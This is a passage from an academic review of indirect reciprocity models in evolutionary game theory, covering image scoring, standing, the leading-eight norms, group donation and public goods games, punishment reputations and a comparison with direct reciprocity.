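| Simple standing | 1.50 | 1.35 | 0.63 |
| Stern judging | 1.50 | 1.03 | 0.63 |
| Shunning | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.27 |

Discriminators do best under simple standing, stern judging and shunning, but they earn as little under shunning as under image scoring. A norm can therefore be stable without producing much cooperation, and it achieves both only if players can refuse to help a bad recipient without losing their good reputation. ALLC players fare worse under stern judging than under simple standing, which makes it harder for them to spread by chance, but some players get a bad reputation for being generous.

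### The leading eight

Norms differ in how much an observer has to know. Under a first-order norm such as image scoring, the observer judges the donor only by the donor's action. A second-order norm also uses the recipient's reputation, and a third-order norm adds the donor's previous reputation. With two actions and two possible reputations, there are 4 first-order norms, 16 second-order norms and 256 third-order norms. The third-order total is 2^8 because an observer can call the donor good or bad in each of eight situations.

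In *How should we define goodness?* (2004), Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched all 256 norms in their framework, studying how reputations change under each norm and which strategies are stable. A strategy specifies whether a donor helps in each of four situations, depending on whether the donor and the recipient are good or bad. That makes 16 strategies, including ALLC and ALLD, and 4,096 combinations of a norm and a strategy.

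For each combination, they asked whether the strategy could become common and keep out the other 15 under the same norm, and how much cooperation it achieved. Eight norms combined stability with a high level of cooperation. Their second paper, *The leading eight* (2006), examines what these norms have in common. All eight agree on the following judgements:

| Donor | Recipient | Donor's reputation after helping | Donor's reputation after refusing |
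|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Good | Bad |
| Good | Bad | Norms differ | Good |
| Bad | Good | Good | Bad |
| Bad | Bad | Norms differ | Norms differ |

Ohtsuki and Iwasa explain the shared judgements by the requirements that a successful norm has to meet. People who help each other must be able to keep a good reputation, and anyone who refuses to help a good person must be identifiable as a defector. Good players must be able to refuse defectors without losing their reputation, or they would face the same dilemma as under image scoring. And someone who has become bad by accident must be able to regain a good reputation by helping a good person, so that one mistake doesn't exclude them permanently.

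Three judgements remain open, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 norms:

| Norm | Good donor helps bad recipient | Bad donor helps bad recipient | Bad donor refuses bad recipient | Information needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Sugden's standing) | Good | Good | Bad | Third-order |
| 2 | Bad | Good | Bad | Third-order |
| 3 (simple standing) | Good | Good | Good | Second-order |
| 4 | Good | Bad | Good | Third-order |
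| 5 | Bad | Good | Good | Third-order |
| 6 (stern judging) | Bad | Bad | Good | Second-order |
| 7 | Good | Bad | Bad | Third-order |
| 8 | Bad | Bad | Bad | Third-order |

The strategies matched to the eight norms differ only in how a bad donor treats a bad recipient. Under all eight, donors help good recipients, and good donors refuse bad ones. Under norms 1 and 2, a bad donor helps a bad recipient because helping restores the donor's reputation and refusing does not. Under the other six, the donor refuses because helping brings no advantage over refusing.

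None of the eight is a first-order norm. Simple standing and stern judging need the least information because they do not depend on the donor's previous reputation. A bad player can therefore become good by refusing to help another bad player, which Sigmund finds rather odd. Sugden's standing prevents this, but it requires observers to know the donor's previous reputation as well.

### How far the result reaches

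Ohtsuki and Iwasa's stability test compares strategies under the same norm, so a newcomer may act differently from everyone else but has to accept their judgements of who is good. *Evolutionary stability and resistance to cheating in an indirect reciprocity model* (Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta, 2013) lets newcomers bring their own norm. In its model, every player sees every action correctly and judges it by their own rules, but intended help sometimes fails.

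Comparing all 4,096 combinations with one another would have taken more than 15 million tests. Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta therefore began with the combinations that could resist every other strategy under the same norm, and tested only these against newcomers with different norms. All of them resisted the newcomers. The leading eight had the highest payoffs of the stable combinations at every error rate and benefit-to-cost ratio tested, with ratios ranging from 1.2 to 3.

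This result doesn't single out one of the eight. Sigmund reports that simple standing and stern judging have no advantage over each other when the population contains only their followers and everyone sees everything. The two norms differ only in how they judge people who help bad recipients, which followers of either norm never intend to do. When the population also includes ALLC players, who do help bad recipients, stern judging has a slight advantage if the two norms start out equally common.

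Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta also considered cheaters who sometimes defect on good recipients and keep their good reputation when nobody sees them do it. They found that an honest population resists such cheaters only if the probability of discovery is high enough relative to the cost and benefit of help, a condition of the same form as q > c/b. A better norm therefore makes justified refusals safe, but cooperation still requires a high enough chance that others will learn of unjustified ones.

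Ohtsuki and Iwasa's result also depends on public reputations. As Sigmund describes their assumption, a single observer judges each interaction and everyone else adopts the verdict. This assumption matters more for the leading eight than for image scoring, because their judgement of a donor depends on the recipient's reputation.

### Simple rules that survive

Nowak and Sigmund knew in 1998 that discriminators harm their own reputation by refusing bad recipients. They thought Sugden's concept of standing was probably closer to how real communities work. But they pointed out that someone who sees a refusal may not know whether the recipient deserved it, and that the resulting mistakes can spread. Players need less information to use image scoring, so researchers have kept looking for conditions under which first-order information is enough.

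*Indirect Reciprocity, Image-Scoring and Moral Hazard* (Brandt and Sigmund, 2005) considers players who get to know more people over time, so that q grows during the game. *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation* summarizes the paper's finding that discriminators who trust strangers can then coexist stably with ALLC players. Sigmund adds that this mixture can repel small numbers of defectors, which the mixture with a constant q cannot reliably do. Cooperation can therefore last in this model even though discriminators don't displace ALLC players.

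In 2011, Ulrich Berger proposed another solution, which Sigmund calls tolerant scoring. Donors look at two of the recipient's past actions instead of one, and forgive a single refusal. They ignore whom the recipient refused, so this is still a first-order rule.

To see why a second observation helps, let r be the probability that any one of a player's past actions looks like help. As before, r = a + sy(1 − 2a) for a player who intends to help in a fraction y of cases. If donors refuse only when both actions look like refusals, the player earns

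bs[1 − (1 − r)²] − csy.

The payoff is now a curve instead of a straight line. Helping more often gains a lot for players who rarely help, but little for those who nearly always do, because donors would have forgiven them an occasional refusal. It can therefore be best to help most of the time but not always, and discriminators may come closer to this than ALLC players do.

With b = 3, c = 1, a = 0.1 and s = 0.9, the best frequency of intended help is about 93%. Tolerant discriminators intend to help 95% of the time and earn 1.719 per round. An ALLC player among them earns 1.713, and an ALLD player earns 0.51. Tolerant discriminators therefore keep both out, although their advantage over ALLC is so small that chance could easily outweigh it in a small population. They also earn more than discriminators under simple standing, because donors forgive most accidents.

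At these error rates, tolerant scoring keeps out both rivals if help is worth between about 1.25 and 3.5 times its cost. If help is worth more, occasionally losing it does enough harm that ALLC players do better. With errors of 1%, the upper limit rises to about 26 times the cost. Rarer errors therefore widen the range in which tolerant scoring works, but they don't make ordinary image scoring work in long games.

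Ulrich Berger and Ansgar Grüne argued more generally in 2016 that the failure of image scoring depends on having only two possible scores. In their model with a wider range of scores, implementation errors can make cooperation more stable instead of destroying it. Without errors, everyone in a population of discriminators helps, so ALLC players earn the same as the rest. With errors, discriminators have someone to refuse, and the wider range lets them do so without immediately losing their good reputation.

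Image scoring also works in some later models, for example when people play in groups, when donors are occasionally generous towards bad recipients or when people play only with their neighbours. Some real reputation systems also work with first-order information. Sigmund gives the example of eBay, where ratings collected over six months recorded customers' satisfaction with their trading partners but ignored the customers' own reputations. Such a rating combines many transactions, so a single complaint does much less damage than under the two-valued image scoring of 1998.

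## Reputations in groups redrawn at random, from 2005 on

In pairs, image scoring fails because ALLC players keep a better reputation than the discriminators who punish defectors. Shinsuke Suzuki and Eizo Akiyama, who began publishing on reputation in larger groups in 2005, left ALLC players out of their earlier work on how strategies spread in groups. In *Three-person game facilitates indirect reciprocity under image scoring* (2007), they included ALLC players and found that a third player can remove their reputational advantage over discriminators.

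### The model

One generation runs as follows:

1. Everyone in an infinitely large population starts with a good reputation.
2. The players split at random into groups of n.
3. Each group plays the n-person donation game once. The players are a mixture of ALLC players, ALLD players and strict discriminators, and an intended act of help succeeds with probability s.
4. Everyone gets a new reputation under image scoring.
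5. With probability w, the groups dissolve and the players go back to step 2, taking their reputations with them. Otherwise the generation ends, and strategies that earned more than average increase their share.

The only errors are failed attempts to help, since nobody misreads an action or helps by accident. Suzuki and Akiyama mostly use w = 0.95 and s = 0.99, which means 20 rounds on average and one failure in a hundred attempts.

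### Why a third player matters

Suppose everyone is a discriminator and A gets a bad reputation by accidentally failing to help. If the players meet in pairs, A's next partner, B, refuses to help A and gets a bad reputation. A helps B, who had a good reputation when they met, and becomes good again. The population still has one player with a bad reputation, now B instead of A.

In a group of three, A's next co-players B and C both refuse, which leaves two bad players. They probably end up in different groups in the next round, where their four co-players refuse, and so on. In groups of n, each bad player produces n − 1 new ones per round as long as bad players are rare.

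In pairs, an ALLC player in a population of discriminators stays out of this chain, because the partner sees the player's good reputation and helps. In a group of three, the ALLC player is with two discriminators, and if either of them has a bad reputation, the other refuses to help. The ALLC player then also goes without that help, despite having a good reputation.

If everyone is a discriminator and a share g of players have a good reputation, the share in the next round is sg in pairs but sg² in groups of three, because both co-players have to be good. With s = 0.99, 91% of players in pairs have a good reputation in round 10. In groups of three, the share falls to 93% in round 4, 73% in round 6, 28% in round 8 and less than 1% in round 10.

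The next table gives average total payoffs in a population of discriminators with b = 3, c = 1, w = 0.95 and s = 0.99.

| Strategy | Pairs | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminator | 33.3 | 9.5 |
| Rare ALLC player | 39.0 | −3.5 |
| Rare ALLD player | 3.0 | 3.0 |

In pairs, ALLC players do better than discriminators and can spread. In groups of three they make a loss, partly because other players' refusals harm them too, and partly because they keep helping, and so losing c, for the rest of the game after almost everyone else has stopped.

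The same recursion gives the range in which discriminators are stable. In each round, a discriminator in a group of three earns s(b − c)g² on average. The sum of g² over all rounds, with each round weighted by the chance that it takes place, is 4.8, so a discriminator earns 4.8s(b − c) in total. A rare defector earns sb in the first round and nothing after that. Discriminators therefore earn more than a rare defector if 4.8(b − c) > b, or c/b < 0.79.

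The range also has a lower limit. If c/b is below about 0.05, ALLC players can invade, because the extra help they receive while many players are still good outweighs all that they later lose. Between these limits, the strict discriminator is an ESS against ALLC and ALLD. Suzuki and Akiyama find that the range widens as w increases. They extend the result to groups of more than three in *Evolutionary stability of first-order-information indirect reciprocity in sizable groups* (2008).

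### Three possible outcomes

An ESS can keep rare newcomers out, but that doesn't tell us whether a population will ever get there. Suzuki and Akiyama therefore ran 10,000 simulations of the three-person game from random starting mixtures. The outcome depends on c/b:

- Above about 0.8, ALLD always takes over.
- Between about 0.4 and 0.8, either discriminators or ALLD players take over, depending on the starting mixture. The smaller c/b is, the more often discriminators win.
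- Below about 0.4, there is a third possibility, a lasting mixture of discriminators and ALLC players.

With b = 3 and c = 1, all three outcomes are possible. If the population contains only discriminators and defectors, discriminators need a share of about 67% to take over, compared with 35% in pairs. A strict discriminator in a group of three helps only if neither co-player is known as a defector, so discriminators find it harder to support each other while defectors are common.

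Without defectors, the mixture settles at about 37% discriminators and 63% ALLC players, unless more than roughly two thirds of the players start as discriminators, in which case discriminators displace ALLC completely.

The mixture of discriminators and ALLC players exists in pairs too, but defectors eventually replace it. In groups of three, if chance reduces the number of discriminators, defectors increase for a while, but discriminators then drive them out and the mixture returns. Suzuki and Akiyama point out that even a small disturbance can temporarily move the population away from the mixture, so the mixture is not stable in the strictest mathematical sense.

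### Stable but uncooperative

Cooperation in a population of discriminators dies out within about ten rounds. With w = 0.95 and s = 0.99, players help only 24% of the time over an average game and earn about a quarter of what full cooperation would bring. The strict discriminator resists ALLC, the strategy of always helping, because its own population has mostly stopped cooperating and unconditional helpers do badly there. Evolutionary stability is therefore a poor measure of success here.

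The frequency of help depends on the length of the game and the error rate, but not on b or c. Suzuki and Akiyama note that cooperation reaches a reasonable level if w is not too large. For example, if games last five rounds on average, discriminators in groups of three help 67% of the time, because many games end before refusals have spread. Longer games make cooperation easier under direct reciprocity, but here they make it easier to deter defectors while leaving more time for cooperation to collapse.

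In the mixture with ALLC players, about 97% of acts are helpful (again with b = 3 and c = 1), because ALLC players interrupt the chain of refusals. A player with a bad reputation meets two co-players, and if 37% of the population are discriminators, an average of 0.73 of them refuse. The refusals that follow an accident therefore become fewer and fewer. If discriminators make up more than half of the population, the average is above one and the refusals multiply.

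Neither discriminators nor ALLC players can sustain cooperation by themselves. Suzuki and Akiyama call discriminators the shield, because they keep defectors out, and ALLC players the nucleus, because they keep reputations good. Both terms come from Bjørn Lomborg's 1996 model of direct reciprocity.

This solution requires a higher ratio of benefit to cost in larger groups. Refusals multiply unless discriminators make up less than 1/(n − 1) of the population. But if errors are rare, discriminators must also make up about c/b of the population for helping to be worth its cost. Both conditions can hold only if b/c is larger than about n − 1. In a group of ten, help would have to be worth more than about nine times its cost.

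### Large groups

In very large groups, one regrouping is almost enough to end cooperation among discriminators. If a share s of players has a good reputation after the first round, a discriminator wants to help in the second with probability sⁿ⁻¹, the chance that all n − 1 co-players are good. Enough discriminators then fail to help that almost nobody finds an entirely good group in the third round. With n = 20 and s = 0.99, the chance of finding one is only 2%.

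The payoffs of the first two rounds are therefore enough to work out when defection pays. A discriminator earns s(b − c) in the first round and sⁿ(b − c) in the second, which takes place with probability w. A rare defector earns sb in the first round and nothing in the second. Discriminators do better if

s(b − c)(1 + wsⁿ⁻¹) > sb.

Dividing by sb and rearranging gives the condition that Suzuki and Akiyama report for large groups:

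c/b < wsⁿ⁻¹ / (1 + wsⁿ⁻¹).

With w = 0.95 and s = 0.99, the right side is about 0.44 for n = 20 and 0.37 for n = 50. It never exceeds 1/2, however long the game is. In a large group, help must therefore be worth more than twice its cost, because discriminators have only one later round in which to recover what they lost to a defector in the first.

The table shows the limit and the frequency of help for different group sizes. It includes all rounds, which slightly raises the limit for n = 20.

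| Group size | Discriminators keep ALLD out if c/b is below | Frequency of help among discriminators |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.79 | 24% |
| 5 | 0.67 | 15% |
| 10 | 0.55 | 11% |
| 20 | 0.45 | 9% |
| 50 | 0.37 | 8% |

In a group of 50 discriminators, the help counted in the last column comes almost entirely from the first two rounds. After that, the group behaves like a group of defectors. Reputation therefore works less well at this size than the gradual tightening of the condition for stability might suggest.

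### Cycles in groups of four

Players could also be less strict. In a group of four, a strategy can specify whether to help for each possible number of good co-players, from zero to three, which gives 16 strategies. A generous discriminator might help if at least one, or at least two, of the three are good.

Suzuki and Akiyama (2008), in *n人ゲームにおける間接互恵性の周期的・カオス的ダイナミクス*, a paper on cycles and chaos in indirect reciprocity, let all 16 compete with b = 10, c = 1, w = 0.9 and s = 0.99. None of them is an ESS under these conditions. Without mutation, the population settles down with very little cooperation. With mutation, which keeps reintroducing every strategy, cooperation usually rises and falls in cycles:

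1. Strict discriminators replace the defectors.
2. Their refusals spread and their payoffs fall, so generous discriminators or ALLC players replace them.
3. Defectors exploit the generous players and take over again.

Strict discriminators cannot invade a population that consists only of defectors. They first need other players to be present whose strategy is, for example, to help only when exactly one co-player is good. Among defectors, these players hardly ever help, so they earn almost the same as defectors and can increase through mutation. But they do help a strict discriminator who is the only good co-player in their group, and they get no help in return. Once the cycle is under way, defectors never make up more than 40% of the population, and strict discriminators no longer need this help.

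As the mutation rate rises, the cycles become more complicated, and at 0.009 they become chaotic. Strategies such as helping only when one or all three co-players are good then also invade the strict discriminators, which makes the cycle irregular. At 0.010 the cycles are regular again, and at 0.011 the population settles at a constant mixture of strategies. Suzuki and Akiyama believe this was the first demonstration of chaos in indirect reciprocity. Nowak and Sigmund had found a similar sequence for direct reciprocity in pairs in 1993, which suggests that the instability does not come from reputations as such.

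Cooperation hardly develops in this model if b is less than eight times c. This requirement is much stricter than the stability conditions above, and it may better indicate what image scoring can achieve in groups when players have many strategies to choose from.

### Excusing refusals

The collapse of strict discriminators and the cycles both begin because image scoring does not excuse justified refusals. The leading-eight norms do excuse them in pairs, and in 2026 Wei and colleagues asked which norms excuse them in groups.

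Wei and colleagues considered norms that depend on the player's action, the player's own reputation and the number of co-players with a good reputation. In a group of three, this number can be zero, one or two, so a norm has to cover 12 cases and a strategy six. That makes 262,144 combinations of a norm and a strategy, and they tested each for stability against every other strategy under the same norm.

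They used a public goods game with a multiplier R and set all error rates to 2%. The next table gives the equivalent benefit-to-cost ratio in a donation game for each value of R.

| R | Equivalent b/c | Stable combinations that support cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 656 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 250 |
| 1.1 | 1.16 | 128 |
| 1.02 | 1.03 | 24 |

The 128 combinations that survive at R = 1.1 also produce the most cooperation. With R = 2, their payoffs are more than 91% of what a population without errors would earn. Their norms agree on five of the 12 judgements:

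- Helping when all co-players are good earns a good reputation, whatever the player's reputation was before (two cases).
- Refusing when all co-players are good earns a bad reputation (two cases).
- A good player who refuses because exactly one co-player is bad keeps a good reputation (one case).

Wei and colleagues summarize this as "all good, help; one bad, halt". The other seven judgements are free, which gives 2⁷ = 128 norms, each with exactly one stable cooperative strategy. In groups of four, a norm consists of 16 judgements. Five are again fixed and 11 are free, so there are 2,048 successful norms. In pairs, five of the eight judgements are fixed and three are free, which gives the leading eight.

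In groups, a norm that resembles the leading eight must also specify how many co-players have to be bad before a refusal is excused. It could require all of them to be bad, or most of them, but Wei and colleagues find that the strictest version, which tolerates no bad co-players, works best. A rare defector nearly always meets co-players who are otherwise good, so if they tolerated one bad member, the defector would never go without help. Groups with two bad members are so rare in a cooperative population that how the norm judges them hardly matters.

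The strategy is almost the same as Suzuki and Akiyama's strict discriminator, but an accident now has limited consequences. Suppose A fails to help by mistake. In the next round, A's two co-players refuse and keep their good reputations, while A helps and becomes good again. The accident has cost three acts of help, and then it is over. If an observer wrongly gives A a bad reputation, it costs only the two refusals. This explains the formula that Wei and colleagues derive for small error rates, in which payoffs fall short of full cooperation by a fraction of

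3 × (rate of accidental refusals) + 2 × (rate of wrongly assigned bad reputations).

With both rates at 2%, the loss is about 10%. Under image scoring, the two co-players would also have gained bad reputations, and the loss would have kept growing.

The 128 norms still differ in how well they resist defectors. At these error rates, the least resistant require R above about 1.09, and the most resistant require R above about 1.01. In a donation game, these values correspond to benefit-to-cost ratios of 1.15 and 1.02. Groups of three can therefore sustain cooperation even if the benefit of help barely exceeds its cost, provided that everyone agrees about everyone's reputation.

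Wei and colleagues asked the language models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge actions in the three-person game. The models mostly followed image scoring. Even when given background on successful norms, they approved of refusing to cooperate because of one bad co-player in only a minority of cases.

### Tipping points

A norm that can keep reputations good may still be unable to restore them once they have turned bad. Ohtsuki and Iwasa found that when players interact in pairs, reputations under a given norm and strategy always reach the same long-run level, wherever they start. Wei and colleagues find that when players interact in groups, 12 of the 128 successful combinations have two possible long-run levels, one where most players are good and one where almost everybody is bad.

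The cause is how bad players recover. Under one norm, bad players become good only by helping two good co-players, while good players lose their good reputation only by refusing to help such a pair. Suppose nobody refuses by accident, but observers wrongly assign a bad reputation in 5% of cases and a good one in 0.01%.

If 10% of players are good, a bad player has a 1% chance of meeting two good co-players. Out of 10,000 players, about 86 then regain a good reputation in each round and 50 lose theirs, so the share of good players rises until it reaches about 94%. If only 5% are good, the chance of meeting two of them is 0.25%. About 24 players then regain a good reputation in each round and 25 lose theirs, so the share of good players falls towards zero.

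In pairs, a bad player would need to meet only one good partner to recover. Even with 5% good players, about 450 bad players would recover per round, so the trap does not exist in pairs.

A population that has fallen below the tipping point does not recover just because accidents become rarer again. Wei and colleagues suggest two ways to avoid the trap. One is to choose a norm that lets bad players redeem themselves even when good co-players are scarce, as most of the 128 norms do. The other is to keep wrongly assigned bad reputations from greatly outnumbering wrongly assigned good ones, because a few undeserved good reputations can help a population in which most players are bad. In the combination they examined most closely, the trap disappeared when the wrongly assigned bad reputations were at most about 20 times as common as the good ones.

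### How strict to be when opinions differ

In the models described so far, all players agree on who is good. In *Indirect reciprocity in the public goods game with collective reputations* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2025), each of the 60 players instead keeps a private opinion of every other player. Random groups of ten play a public goods game. Members see what the others in their group do, and each outsider has a 90% chance of observing the game. Observers misread an action 5% of the time.

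To apply the leading-eight norms to groups, players judge a group good if the share of their nine co-players they consider good reaches a threshold, called the group assessment criterion. Criteria of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 require at least one, four and seven good co-players, respectively. Players then treat the group as they would a single recipient.

In each simulation, one leading-eight strategy competes with ALLC and ALLD. For all eight, a moderate criterion allows cooperation at lower returns than a lenient or strict one. Defectors go unpunished if players are too lenient, while players who are too strict refuse so often that their co-players can no longer distinguish justified refusals from unjustified ones.

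This differs from the rule of stopping as soon as one co-player is bad because that rule relies on public reputations. If each of nine co-players has a 5% chance of having an undeserved bad reputation with a particular observer, that observer will find all nine good only 63% of the time. Two observers will also often disagree about whether a refusal was justified. A tolerant criterion makes single mistakes less important but lets a few defectors through.

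Some strategies benefit more than others. Simple standing, stern judging and two other norms let bad players regain a good reputation by refusing to cooperate in a bad group. Under a strict criterion, most groups count as bad, so defectors can gain good reputations by refusing as they always do. With a criterion of 0.9, more than 70% of defectors have a good reputation under these norms. The other four norms don't reward defectors in this way and can sustain cooperation at lower returns. Two of them, however, are vulnerable to strict criteria, because their followers then give good reputations to fewer and fewer people.

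When players could choose between criteria of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, they tended to become stricter if cooperation brought low returns and more lenient if it brought high returns. This tendency was clearest under norms where helping a bad group counts as bad. Under norms where it counts as good, the choice of criterion hardly mattered.

Cooperation still requires much higher returns here than with public reputations. Wei and colleagues report that the four more successful strategies can maintain some cooperation when the multiplier is slightly less than half the group size. In a group of ten, a multiplier of five corresponds to help worth nine times its net cost. The two models also differ in group size and in how strategies spread, so private opinions may not be the only reason for the gap.

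The small population also allows some direct reciprocity, because a given former co-player has a 15% chance of being in a player's next group.

Sometimes people may know even less, because they can see how well a group did but not who contributed. Nax, Perc and colleagues (2015), in *Stability of cooperation under image scoring in group interactions*, call reputations based on such information "group scoring". Every member gets the same score, even a lone defector among nine cooperators. *Groups and scores* (2018) makes the related point that coarser information reduces how much one person can gain from building a reputation. In a reshuffled population under pure group scoring, a defector keeps all the benefit of defecting but shares the damage to their reputation with people they will probably never meet again.

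### Reputations for punishing

A different approach is to track who punishes. *Reputation based on punishment rather than generosity allows for evolution of cooperation* (dos Santos and Wedekind, 2015) simulates 500 players who play an average of five public goods games per generation, each in a new random group. After each game, members can pay to fine those who did not contribute, and the fine costs the defector more than it costs the punisher.

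The simulations compare two kinds of reputation in the same game. Generosity scoring bases a player's reputation on whether they contributed last time, while punishment scoring bases it on whether they punished defectors. Players contribute if enough of their co-players have the reputation they are looking for, and the number required also evolves.

All simulations started with defectors who never punished. Larger groups cooperated less under both scoring systems. Cooperation rarely developed under generosity scoring, but punishment scoring led to more cooperation and still worked in larger groups.

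The difference comes from how a single good co-player affects a player's incentive to contribute. Under generosity scoring, knowing that someone else will contribute gives a player no immediate reason to do the same, because contributing still costs c(1 − r/n), where r is the multiplier. Knowing that someone will punish does give a player a reason, as long as the fine is larger than this cost. Players therefore do well by contributing whenever they recognize at least one punisher. Their contributions also benefit the punishers, who can then recover the cost of punishing and spread.

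Players also need less information under punishment scoring. A player in a group of ten who has a 10% chance of forgetting each co-player's reputation remembers all nine only 39% of the time. But if two of the nine are known punishers, the player remembers at least one of them 99% of the time. dos Santos and Wedekind accordingly found that punishment scoring was much more robust to forgetting.

Cooperation could still collapse. Players who always contributed and punished sometimes replaced those who took reputations into account. They were then replaced by players who contributed but did not punish, who were replaced in turn by defectors. A third system, with reputations for rewarding contributors, often started cooperation but did not sustain it, because players who contributed but did not reward others did better.

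The model also makes punishment reputations unusually reliable, because each player either always punishes or never does. Anyone who sees a player impose one fine knows that player will punish again. If people could punish once to gain a reputation and then stop, players would have less reason to contribute when they recognized a single punisher.

dos Santos and Wedekind doubted that norms like standing could work in large groups, because an observer would need to know the reputations of all of a player's co-players to judge a refusal. The 128 successful norms show that such norms can be very effective in groups of three, but they don't answer this objection, since their success depends on everyone having the same information.

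### Singling out the defector

All these difficulties arise because a player has to help the whole group or nobody. In *Integrating upstream and downstream reciprocity stabilizes cooperator-defector coexistence in N-player giving games*, Sasaki, Uchida and colleagues (2025) let players choose whom to help. Their reciprocators help everyone in the new group if they received help in the previous round, a form of paying it forward. Otherwise, they divide the benefit only among co-players with good reputations.

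Without any cost for keeping track of all this, reciprocators and defectors coexist if b is more than twice c. The share of reciprocators is then

1 − [c/(b − c)]^(1/(n−1)).

With b = 3 and c = 1, reciprocators make up 50% of players in pairs, 29% in groups of three and 7% in groups of ten. They help in three quarters of rounds whatever the group size, but they are so rare in groups of ten that only about 6% of all players help in a given round. Defectors survive because reciprocators who have just received help do not exclude anyone.

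ALLC players cannot upset this balance, but largely because the model gives a good reputation only to players who behave exactly like reciprocators. ALLC players therefore count as bad even though they always help. Real observers would need to see a player in several situations to distinguish an ALLC player from a reciprocator.

Groups can also decide whom to let in. Nakamaru and Yokoyama (2014), in *The Effect of Ostracism and Optional Participation on the Evolution of Cooperation*, simulate groups in which people consider each other's reputations before they play. Cooperation lasted when every member had to agree before a candidate could join, but not when anyone could join and candidates only chose whether to take part. Excluding a defector protects the other members without withholding help from them, but the groups are then no longer random.

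## Direct and indirect reciprocity compared, 2006 to 2016

Carried reputations make cooperation possible after regrouping. In *Evolution of indirect reciprocity in groups of various sizes and comparison with direct reciprocity* (online 2006, print 2007), Suzuki and Akiyama compared how easily cooperation is established this way and in groups that stay together. They found that without errors, direct reciprocity in fixed groups and indirect reciprocity under standing require exactly the same conditions. Image scoring requires stricter conditions.

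### The same condition for fixed and redrawn groups

Suppose a share x of the population are reciprocators, the rest are ALLD players, and nobody makes errors. In fixed groups, reciprocators stop helping as soon as any co-player refuses. In redrawn groups, they are strict discriminators. In both cases, a reciprocator has earned c less than an ALLD player after the first round.

In a fixed group, reciprocators can make up for this only if none of their co-players is a defector, which happens with probability xⁿ⁻¹. They then earn b − c in every later round, and there are w/(1−w) later rounds on average, so they do better than defectors if

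xⁿ⁻¹ (b − c) w/(1 − w) > c.

If the groups are redrawn and the norm is standing, all defectors have a bad reputation from the second round on. Reciprocators keep their good reputation because they refuse only when the group contains a defector. In each later round, a reciprocator's new co-players are again all reciprocators with probability xⁿ⁻¹. Everyone in such a group earns b − c, and nobody helps in the other groups. The average payoffs and the condition are the same as in fixed groups.

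Regrouping spreads the gains more evenly among reciprocators. If half the population are reciprocators, groups have three members and w is 0.9, a quarter of the reciprocators in fixed groups cooperate in every later round and the rest in none. With regrouping, each reciprocator cooperates in about a quarter of the later rounds. This difference doesn't affect replicator dynamics, which depend only on average payoffs.

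### Why image scoring needs more reciprocators

Under image scoring, discriminators lose their good reputation whenever they refuse to help because of a defector. Suppose 70% of the population are discriminators and groups have three members. In the second round, 49% of the discriminators have two good co-players. Only these 49% help and keep a good reputation, so in the third round the share with two good co-players is (0.7 × 0.49)², or 12%. In the fourth round it is less than 1%. In fixed groups, or under standing, the share would stay at 49% for the rest of the game.

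The next table shows the shares of reciprocators needed under image scoring alongside the earlier figures for fixed groups, again with b = 3, c = 1, w = 0.9 and no errors.

| Group size | Fixed groups, or redrawn groups under standing | Redrawn groups under image scoring |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6% | 37% |
| 3 | 24% | 68% |
| 5 | 49% | 85% |
| 10 | 73% | 94% |

For pairs, the figure for image scoring follows from a short argument. Discriminators and defectors act differently only when they meet a good partner. The discriminator then pays c for a good reputation, which brings b in the next round if there is one and the new partner is also a discriminator. Helping is therefore worth wbx on average, and discriminators do better if

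x > c/(wb).

Under image scoring, longer games hardly lower the threshold, since it can't fall below c/b. In groups of three, raising w from 0.9 to 0.99 reduces the share needed only from 68% to 65% under image scoring, compared with a drop from 24% to 7% if the groups are fixed.

The argument for pairs also applies to simple standing, under which anyone who refuses a bad partner becomes good. Defectors can then regain a good reputation by refusing each other, and discriminators again need a share of 37%. The equality between fixed and redrawn groups therefore requires a version of standing like Sugden's, under which a bad player who refuses to help stays bad.

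All these figures assume that players know everyone's reputation. In *The Good, the Bad and the Discriminator*, Brandt and Sigmund (2005) find that when players interact in pairs and donors know only a fraction q of reputations, the threshold share of discriminators under image scoring becomes c/(wbq). If donors know half the reputations, the threshold rises from 37% to 74%. Permanent partners don't have this problem because each experiences everything the other does in the game.

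### What errors change

Suzuki and Akiyama found that with errors, the condition for direct reciprocity is close to the condition for image scoring instead. In pairs, the two are identical when nearly everyone is a reciprocator. Suppose an intended act of help succeeds with probability s. A tit-for-tat player intends to help if the partner helped in the last round, and a discriminator intends to help if the new partner helped somebody else. Both events are equally likely, so in both cases the frequency of help falls by a factor of s from one round to the next. Reciprocators keep out a rare defector if

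ws > c/b.

In larger groups, the comparison depends on the length of the game. The next table shows the minimum benefit-to-cost ratio of help at which reciprocators in groups of three can keep out a rare defector, if one in a hundred intended acts of help fails.

| | 2 rounds on average | 10 rounds | 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redrawn groups, standing | 2.02 | 1.11 | 1.05 |
| Fixed groups | 2.05 | 1.14 | 1.08 |
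| Redrawn groups, image scoring | 2.11 | 1.31 | 1.26 |

In short games, the three conditions are nearly the same because an accidental failure to help has little time to do damage. In longer games, fixed groups do clearly better than redrawn groups under image scoring. If A accidentally fails to help in a fixed group, B and C refuse in the next round. All three have then just seen a co-player refuse, so they all stop helping for good. But the damage stays within that group, whereas regrouping under image scoring spreads it through the population.

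Redrawn groups that use the standing norm do slightly better than fixed groups because the norm lets A make amends. This advantage comes from the norm rather than from regrouping, since members of a fixed group could also excuse justified refusals, as contrite tit-for-tat players do in pairs.

When defectors are common, errors don't narrow the gap between direct reciprocity and image scoring. If 1% of intended help fails, tit-for-tat players still need to make up only about 6% of the population to spread among defectors, while discriminators under image scoring still need to make up about 37%.

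### Adding unconditional cooperators

Brandt and Sigmund also include ALLC players in their comparison of permanent and changing partners. Without errors, the outcome between permanent partners depends on the share of tit-for-tat players when a few defectors appear. With b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.9, there are three possibilities:

- Above 37%, the defectors die out at once.
- Between 6% and 37%, they first spread by exploiting ALLC players. They then die out because most of the players they meet are tit-for-tat players.
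- Below 6%, they take over.

In Brandt and Sigmund's model, the middle range disappears with changing partners and image scoring, and cooperation collapses whenever discriminators make up less than 37% of the population. If every starting mixture of the three strategies is equally likely, cooperation is lost in about 11% of cases with permanent partners and about 60% with changing partners.

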